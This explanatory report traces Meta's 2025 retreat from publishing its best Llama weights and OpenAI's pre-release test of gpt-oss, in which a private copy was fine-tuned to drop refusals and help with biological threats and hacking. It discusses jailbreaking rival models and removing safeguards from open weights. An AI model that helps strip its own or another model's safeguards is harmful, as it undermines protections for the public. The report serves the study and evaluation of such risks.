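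Stelling and colleagues, writing for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth with 21 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18. Meta had the highest score for risk modelling, 41 per cent, because it had published concrete threat scenarios, but it scored only 15 per cent on governance. The reviewers also marked it down for promising to reduce risks to "moderate levels" without defining moderate. These scores measure companies' written promises, which can differ considerably from their practice. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety work more broadly, gave Meta 5 per cent.

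Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after the framework. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, compares what seven companies disclosed about their tests for dangerous capabilities. Llama 4's documentation has about one page on such risks, compared with 16 for OpenAI's o3 and 36 for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Meta reported that it had tested for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but gave almost no details and no numerical results. The table lists how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI classified their models under their own safety frameworks, but lists no classification for Meta. Meta presumably rated Llama 4 Moderate, since it published the weights, but it did not give outsiders enough information to check that rating.

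## Meta's July 2025 statement on superintelligence and open source

Meta was still promoting openness when it released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company wrote that "openness drives innovation". heise online's *Llama 4* reports that Zuckerberg repeated in a launch video that open-source models would prevail. Over the next four months, Llama 4 disappointed many developers, Zuckerberg put new people in charge of Meta's AI work, and some of them discussed building a closed model. On 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

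### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Scout had 109 billion weights and, when compressed, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Maverick had 400 billion and needed a whole server of those chips. A third model, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion. Meta trained Maverick on Behemoth's predictions as well as on ordinary data. The company claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. It said it was not releasing Behemoth yet because the model was still training, which implies that the company meant to release it later.

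The first trouble was over Maverick's high score on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Meta had advertised the score, but it had entered an experimental version that gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, or fifth once the site adjusted for style, while the version people could download ranked 32nd. LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please voters. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models on the site were often tiny.

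Results on other tests were mixed. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, initially gave Maverick 49 points, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fewer than the latest version of DeepSeek's V3, another open-weight model, which scored 53. On a test of understanding long stories, from the fiction site Fiction.live, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 per cent of questions correctly at a length of 120,000 tokens. Maverick scored 28.1 per cent and Scout 15.6, although Meta had advertised Scout as handling 10 million tokens. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up, and denied that Meta had trained them on test questions.

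The two Llama 4 models were competent, but people had come to expect Meta to lead in open models. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) that the time between major Llama versions was growing and that developers considered fewer of the releases exceptional. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times as he left Meta that the team had "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different tests. In his account, quoted by The Decoder, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

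Meta postponed the launch of Behemoth from April to June, and then to autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) adds that staff wondered whether it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a public release, a concern about capability rather than safety.

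### The new lab

On 30 June Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head was Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reports that Meta had just paid more than $14 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI. Zuckerberg told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight".

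Within two weeks, Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead, the New York Times reported on 14 July, citing people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and the teams working on it stopped testing once Meta announced the lab. The talks were preliminary, and any change would have needed Zuckerberg's approval.

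A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". It would continue to release leading open models, had never released everything it developed, and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quotes the statement in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, did not believe that the position was unchanged. He argued that if the lab moved to closed models, it would be a massive change from what Zuckerberg had set out a year earlier, though perhaps the right decision.

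### What Zuckerberg wrote on 30 July

Zuckerberg published his letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on the morning of the day Meta reported its quarterly results. One paragraph of the letter, which is about 600 words long, deals with open source. He wrote that Meta believed in sharing the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns". Meta would therefore have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that building a free society still required Meta to try to empower people as much as possible.

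Mark Zuckerberg's main promise was to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone". He meant an AI that knows its users deeply and helps them pursue their own goals, often through glasses that can see and hear what the wearer does. Meta could keep this promise by putting a closed model into its apps and devices, without publishing any weights.

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would give more people access and stop a few companies from holding all the power. In 2025 he still wanted wide access and more power for individuals, but he described Meta's products as the way to provide them. People can alter and keep a model they download, but if they rely on an assistant in Meta's glasses, they depend on a supplier who can change the terms, which is what Zuckerberg had warned developers about a year earlier. This seems a bigger change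 than the word "careful", which by itself commits Meta to very little.

Zuckerberg did not name any model that Meta would withhold or any capability that would lead it to do so. He also did not mention the thresholds Meta had published in February, so it was unclear whether he was restating them or adding to them. His reference to "novel" concerns suggests an addition, since the February thresholds covered only cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical and biological weapons, but he did not say what the new concerns were.

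One candidate is self-improvement. The letter opens with the claim that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. On the call with investors that afternoon, Zuckerberg gave the example of teams that had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm, so far in low volume. Two Llama 4 models were already public, so he probably did not think this was too dangerous to release. He may have worried about where the trend would lead, but he did not connect it to open source.

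Another candidate comes from *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025), which counted among the risks that superintelligence might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". In the letter, however, that phrase is about companies' purpose in building superintelligence. Zuckerberg was contrasting Meta with unnamed rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work. A developer could pursue or avoid that aim with either open or closed weights.

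### What he told investors

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought bigger returns on its spending. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg replied. He said Meta had always released some models but not others, and he expected it to keep sharing "leading open source models".

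He then said that some models were getting too big for many other people to use practically, and that Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". He also said that there would be "a whole different set of safety concerns" as a company approached "real superintelligence". He ended by repeating that Meta would remain a leader in open source and would continue not to release everything.

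Meta could keep its promise of "leading open source models" by publishing a model that beat every other open model while holding back a stronger one of its own. The distinction between the leading open model and Meta's best model did not matter in 2024, because Meta published its best Llama models.

In his answer, Zuckerberg gave three reasons for withholding a model: its size, the help it would give competitors, and its danger. He combined the first two, but they can lead to different decisions, as three hypothetical models show.

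| Model | If size decides | If competition decides | If safety decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous, but no better than models already public | Withhold | Release | Release |
| Small and ahead of every rival, with no dangerous skills | Release | Withhold | Release |
| Small and mediocre overall, but a great help in making a biological weapon | Release | Release | Withhold |

Size is the weakest of the three reasons to withhold a model's weights. Releasing a model that few people can run does no harm, and people can benefit from it without running it themselves. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion weights, and other companies ran it and sold access. Large models do require hardware that few people own. Llama 4 models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but the computer still has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per weight, Behemoth's weights alone would take up nearly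 two terabytes, enough to fill about 25 H100 chips.

Size matters more when combined with competition. The organisations best able to use a two-trillion-weight model are cloud companies and rival AI laboratories, which could also use it to train smaller, cheaper models, as Meta had done with Behemoth. If Meta published a very strong model of that size, most of the benefit would go to the companies it was trying to beat. On this view, Meta should release models like Scout, which many developers can run, and keep its best large models private.

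If Meta decided which model weights to release based on safety, size would be a poor guide, because a small model that anyone can run may be more dangerous once released than a large one. Meta would have to apply its February rules to each model, and it might still use its own apps to offer a model whose weights it withheld.

Behemoth, the one large model Meta was known to be holding back that summer, does not fit any of Zuckerberg's three reasons very well. It was big, but Meta reportedly delayed it because its performance was disappointing. Companies also withhold models that would be embarrassing to release, a reason Zuckerberg did not mention.

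### Safety, money or nothing new

People disagreed at the time about what the statement meant. Nolan saw a shift and largely accepted the safety explanation. ITdaily's *Is Meta Reversing its Stance on Open-Source AI?* found it striking that Meta, of all companies, was now citing security as a reason to keep AI closed. Siegler had already attributed any retreat to commercial motives, and Zuckerberg himself claimed that Meta's position had not changed.

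Zuckerberg's earlier statements partly support the idea that he was conceding a point about safety. In April 2024 he had already said that a qualitative change in capability could be a reason not to open-source a model, and fifteen months of progress had presumably brought such a change closer. He was also writing about future systems, so he could have been sincere even if no model was dangerous in July 2025.

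But a company acting on safety grounds could normally cite a test result, or at least a type of test, and Zuckerberg cited neither. The lab's leaders had reportedly discussed a closed model more than two weeks before he published the letter, and accounts of that discussion concern performance and strategy. He also did not conclude that openness is the greater danger. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

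The commercial explanation is better supported, but Meta's accounts do not support its simplest version, that the company closed its models to protect sales. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue", and that was still broadly true. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors on the same call that generative AI would not contribute much revenue in 2025 or 2026, and that Meta was building data centres for its own use.

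Meta's spending had grown, and its purpose had changed. The company expected capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and a similar increase in 2026. Zuckerberg's financial reservation in 2024 about releasing weights concerned very expensive models and models that became more of the product itself. The personal superintelligence he described in July 2025, which people would talk to all day through Meta's glasses, was that kind of product, so by his own earlier account, releasing its weights would mean giving away Meta's business.

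Siegler pointed out that Meta had hoped outside developers' work on Llama would push it ahead of its rivals and make it the industry standard, but this had not happened. He suspected that releasing Llama had even helped competitors such as DeepSeek build better models. DeepSeek's documented use of Llama is more modest, as it used two Llama models as the starting point for smaller versions of R1. Siegler expected Meta to adopt Google's policy of keeping its most advanced models closed and releasing older and smaller ones.

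Zuckerberg's claim that little had changed is accurate about his principles, since both of his 2024 reservations, about dangerous capabilities and about money, reappear in his answer to Anmuth. But the claim is misleading about Meta's practice. "We have never released everything" could describe either withholding some models while publishing the best one or withholding the best one, and these are very different policies. As recently as February, Meta had called open-sourcing AI "not optional".

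The evidence suggests that Meta's principles stayed the same while its commercial interests changed, and that safety was at most a secondary reason for its shift in 2025. In August 2026, Griffin and Wagner took a similar view of the period in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, writing that Meta had hired a new team and prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge people to use.

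### Reports of a closed successor

After the call, Meta's plans for Llama faded. Zuckerberg had told investors that the company was making good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and working in parallel on a new generation that would push the frontier "in the next year or so". In August Meta split its new AI organisation into four groups. Wang took direct charge of the group responsible for large language models, including the open Llama models, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*. He had reportedly discussed a closed model in July.

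Meta did not release Llama 4.1, Llama 4.2 or Behemoth that year. The researcher Glenn Lockwood concludes in his notes, *llama 4*, that Meta dropped Behemoth because it performed poorly. In December 2025, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta was developing a new flagship model, code-named Avocado, and might not release its weights. Meta had not announced a decision at that point, but *Life After Llama* records that Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed and came out a year after Llama 4.

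## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harm

On 5 August 2025, six days after Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI had trained a private copy of the larger model to help as much as possible with making biological weapons or breaking into computers. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The company wanted to know how dangerous other people could make the model while it could still withhold the weights.

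### The two models

The larger model has 117 billion weights and uses about 5 billion for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matches o4-mini, one of the company's paid reasoning models, on core reasoning tests, and the smaller one does about as well as the older o3-mini. Both work only with text. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the models. The licence doesn't limit the size of the company using them, so Altman kept his promise not to copy Meta's rule about 700 million users. The models are not strictly open source, because OpenAI described their training data only in outline.

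The scores for gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) are higher than those of DeepSeek's R1 in science and coding but lower in factual recall. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b answered 80.1 per cent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with the 71.5 per cent DeepSeek had reported for R1 in January. It solved 62.4 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 49.2. On SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, it got 16.8 per cent right, compared with R1's 30.1. The two companies ran their tests separately, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. OpenAI attributed the weak factual recall to the model's size. A model that can search the web can look up many of the facts it lacks, and browsing became a central part of the biology test.

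### Why refusals reveal little about an open model

Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated the danger by how often the model refused harmful requests. By that measure, gpt-oss looked safe. When OpenAI wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers about 98 or 99 per cent of the time, a rate similar to o4-mini's.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures describe only the version the developer released. People had already published "uncensored" copies of many open models. The team's own results show that a refusal score can be misleading. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every one. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat OpenAI's estimate of what human experts would score.

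Besides removing refusals, a hostile user can train the model further in a dangerous subject. A laboratory could also do this unintentionally, since fine-tuning a model to be better at ordinary biology may improve it at the dangerous parts too.

OpenAI had recommended testing for such changes in its comment to NTIA, and it included this testing in its revised Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI's tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of a model with the access they will have, and should include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

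### What counts as High

The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk from a known route to such harm, and Critical if it could open a new route.

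In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the help goes beyond what they could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's release doesn't change the rating, whereas under Meta's February rules such a release could allow Meta to publish a model it previously had to withhold.

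The definition does not specify how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it could mean 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people tried to make a weapon, ten would succeed under the first reading and all 100,000 under the second.

OpenAI cannot observe this directly, so it uses tests as substitutes. For each automated test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score that would suggest a model might be High. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers the scores together with other evidence. If a model falls short of the thresholds, the group may conclude that it is not High, or ask for more research.

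For cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do this by automatically running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

Biology was the more pressing worry in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had predicted that the company's upcoming models would reach High. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry.

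### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can train a finished model much further but cannot build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could build such a model would gain little from OpenAI publishing gpt-oss.

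Money may not separate the two kinds of attacker. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments, so the imagined attacker would mainly lack OpenAI's expertise and preparatory work.

The team simulated this attacker with the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI uses for its o-series models. Few real attackers would have software as good. Assembling some of the biology data also took more expertise than a novice would have. The exercise is still relevant to the risk from novices, because a skilled group could train the model and then publish the altered weights for everyone.

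The team fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b but not the weaker gpt-oss-20b. It also left out AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that area and had already had extensive training on software and research tasks.

The team compared the altered model with o3, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the altered model did no better than o3, it was presumably below High as well. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking the public version. The comparison understates the relative risk of gpt-oss in one respect, because a criminal would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards every time they used o3 but would face none with an altered copy of gpt-oss.

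The comparison with o3 concerns absolute risk. To assess marginal risk, the team compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an updated R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than it had in earlier releases, reasoning that it could do little about an open model after publishing it.

### Training the model in biology

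The team first produced a version of gpt-oss that rarely refused unsafe requests and still did about as well on general tests such as GPQA. It then used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method DeepSeek had used to train R1, to make the model better at biology. During this training the model could search the web, and learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. OpenAI already knew from earlier work that browsing raised models' scores on biological risk tests.

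The training data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions and several of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had made one of these with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The team added browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for compiling reports from the web. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team built exercises for that skill by using o3 to put errors into existing procedures.

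OpenAI then ran four of its own benchmarks. An expert at the 80th percentile scored higher than about four-fifths of the experts who took the test.

| Benchmark | Task | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Choose answers known mainly to people who have done the work | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
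| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. For each one, they described a mistake and the failed result, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts answered one question on each of the 52 procedures in the final set, and their 80th-percentile score was only 36.4 per cent.

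Fine-tuning substantially raised the model's scores on many of the biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still beat o3 on only one of the four, by a single point. In the model card, which reports results for the release version instead of the nearly finished one, o3 scored higher on that test too.

### Knowing biology and fixing experiments

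The gap between the model's knowledge and its ability to find mistakes is clearer in the model card. On the tacit knowledge test, every model OpenAI compared, including the altered gpt-oss, beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 per cent. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to work out why an experiment failed, every model did worse than the median expert, who scored 42 per cent.

Dwarkesh Patel had asked Zuckerberg about this skill in 2024, giving the example of someone whose smallpox sample would not grow. Experiments often fail, and a novice with no supervisor has to find out why. OpenAI made ProtocolQA a required part of its assessment, so its conclusion that gpt-oss was below High depended a good deal on the model's weakness at this one task. According to the model card, a text-only model is also less useful in laboratory work that depends on visual observation.

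The team had many copies of the model answer each tacit knowledge question independently and took the most common answer, but scores did not rise. This method removes random errors, so the remaining errors probably came from gaps in knowledge or mistakes that most of the copies shared.

### Comparison with other open models

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was the strongest open model overall, though its lead was usually small. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, the differences between it and the three other models were within the margin of error.

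The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three open rivals, both before and after the fine-tuning. This result fits least well with OpenAI's claim that the release added little risk, because the procedures were not online and the models could not simply have memorised the answers. But even gpt-oss scored below the better human experts, so none of the models did very well.

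The comparison was also uneven in a way that makes gpt-oss look more dangerous. The team did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models, though a real attacker could, or give them the same browsing tools. It used jailbreaks to get them to answer, and tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently based on R1, to estimate how much browsing might help. The closest like-for-like comparison is between the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing and the other models as published. On most of the tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

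OpenAI first used R1-0528 as its main comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and after adding them, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell during the study because two other companies had released new models.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested the models separately. Its four automated benchmarks covered:

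- essential knowledge for working with certain pathogens;
- common methods in molecular biology, with 200 questions;
- virology troubleshooting, with 101 questions that did not require images;
- very rare expert knowledge, with 70 questions needing written answers.

The altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average across these tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people try to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI said the model was less reliable than o3 and went into less depth on this wider set of tests.

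The fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points over R1, a model already in circulation, is small. But it does not show how much more an attacker would have gained from gpt-oss than from R1, because SecureBio compared it with a version of R1 that had not been fine-tuned. SecureBio also finished its work before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared. OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that those two models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

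Scores on such tests have since risen. SecureBio said when announcing its public results dashboard that frontier models have surpassed the human-expert baselines.

### Half the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned during its main training, before any malicious fine-tuning. It used filters it had developed for GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. If this had worked well, it would have been valuable for open models, because users cannot recover knowledge that a model never acquired.

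To see whether halving the data had made a difference, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scored about the same on general tests but had not had its data halved. The team trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as it had with gpt-oss, and ran both models on biology tests. They did about equally well, although the team had expected o4-mini to do better.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that cutting the data this way brought no easy gain in safety, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. Neither conclusion is certain, because the two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing it, since a model may learn a fact from half as many documents. The team acknowledges that further training on the documents its filters removed altogether could make the model more capable than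 the team's own fine-tuning did.

### The cybersecurity test

For the other half of the study, the team trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges range from breaking codes to attacking websites. The training set had 264 challenges, which were high-school level, college level, or unrated. The team held back the professional-level challenges for the final test and used another public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

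The model worked in a command-line environment with standard security tools. It could search the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions and any page that showed the flag.

The team also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. These took longer than the challenges and required the model to combine several steps. In one, it had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop and exploit a series of flaws. The networks were simpler than those of a real company. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but the team expected a professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

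Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. In the model card, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent without hints. OpenAI's paper indicates that models had some success with hints, but its model card reports that none solved a network.

Complete failure on simple networks is evidence that gpt-oss was not High, since a model that cannot get through a small practice network is unlikely to run an attack on a well-defended company by itself. A good score would have been weaker evidence that it was High, because real targets are harder.

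### Why the cyber training helped so little

Removing refusals and improving browsing produced most of the gains in biology but did little to improve hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model did not try to search in 74 per cent of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4 per cent.

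The model's failures mostly had little to do with computer security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, ignoring hints, and giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on long tasks of this general kind, so the team was not surprised that extra practice on hacking exercises made little difference.

The team also tried fine-tuning the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and letting it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the additional methods improved the score by more than four percentage points.

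### What 367 attempts means

An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the team accounted for repeated attempts. It estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of the set at least once.

The simplest way to make such an estimate is to assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, *p*. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is 1 minus that. If *p* is 5 per cent, 12 attempts give a 46 per cent chance of at least one success, and 28 attempts give a 76 per cent chance.

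Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with a second quantity, *α*:

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts. When *α* is 1, the formula is the same as before. When it is smaller, each extra attempt adds less. In a made-up example where *p* is still 5 per cent but *α* is 0.5, reaching 75 per cent takes about 730 attempts instead of 28. The team chose the *p* and *α* that best fitted gpt-oss's actual scores, then extended the curve until it reached 75 per cent.

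This makes 367 a rough figure. The model card describes 16 attempts at each challenge, so 367 is probably far more than the team observed. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, but it may have been unable to solve some of them. In that case, reaching 75 per cent could take many more attempts or be impossible.

How much protection 367 attempts would give depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can work on a private copy, fail hundreds of times unnoticed, and pay only for the computing. The team says this many trials could be feasible for well-resourced attackers in that situation. Someone trying to break into a live network undetected has a good reason not to make hundreds of attempts, so the estimate is more reassuring about break-ins than about the search for new vulnerabilities.

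### What the test could have missed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. That seems a safer way to read the gpt-oss results than the "worst-case" label in the paper's title, because Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better than they did.

OpenAI's fine-tuning data was fairly small and had gaps. It included many code-breaking challenges but no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also used basic tools, while other researchers had improved hacking performance by having one AI agent divide the work among several others. An attacker could combine gpt-oss with other models or use specialised software. If better methods appear, OpenAI can test gpt-oss again, but it can't withdraw the released weights.

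The measurements were also noisy, with a margin of error of several percentage points on some tests, enough to hide a real difference between two models. The ranking of the models changed from one benchmark to another, and test scores omit some of what makes a model useful to an attacker, such as how easy it is to fine-tune or how often it invents facts.

Another limitation is that the study involved no novices. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what people with basic training could do with a model's help, but the team measured how well the model answered questions. Those results could overstate or understate what a novice could do. A novice might get excellent instructions but lack the manual skill to follow them, or get mediocre advice but try several of the model's suggestions and find one that works. An uplift study like those in Meta's framework would test the threshold more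 directly, but it would take much longer and require people to work with a maliciously fine-tuned model.

After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems in gpt-oss. Their findings could help the makers of later models.

### How the results entered the decision to release

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the launch, which Altman had postponed in July for further safety work. Outside experts, including METR (2025), had also commented on the method, though their brief was narrow. The advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training software. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

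The most important finding was that gpt-oss was below High, because the framework then did not require OpenAI to put special safeguards in place before release. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which the framework did not require for a model below High, and decided that it would not. OpenAI was therefore claiming both that the absolute risk was tolerable and that the marginal risk was small.

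OpenAI attributed only part of its decision to the study. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and that they did not aim to determine its risk conclusively. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, no longer mentions the decision in its abstract. That version says the results led the researchers to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". OpenAI has not published what result would have made it cancel the launch, though a High rating would have made the launch very hard to justify.

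For a High model, OpenAI lists safeguards such as resisting jailbreaks, monitoring users, and limiting access to people it trusts. None of these would work once the weights were published. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company has released a High model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other company, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If the other company had published its weights, it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish its own and still be more protective.

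Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of small advances could also reach that level. They thought that continuing to release weights safely would probably require developers to find new methods, such as training models to resist harmful fine-tuning, and society to invest more in defences against biological and cyber threats.

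## What outside reviewers and later evidence say about the gpt-oss test

OpenAI designed the malicious fine-tuning test, ran it and judged the results itself. It consulted outside groups, including METR, which published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025. METR thought OpenAI had acted on nearly all of its urgent advice, but METR could not find out what score would have made the model too dangerous to release.

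### METR's review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, about the criteria for rating a model High, compared the published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential.

OpenAI wanted advice on drawing out dangerous capabilities and on further tests. Each suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, rely on data OpenAI could obtain, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or say whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

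The reviewers also began with results for a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI gave them transcripts from that model after malicious fine-tuning, along with an early draft of the paper and a description of the training data. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving their comments. The advice therefore came early enough to change the study, but METR had to judge the outcome largely from the published paper.

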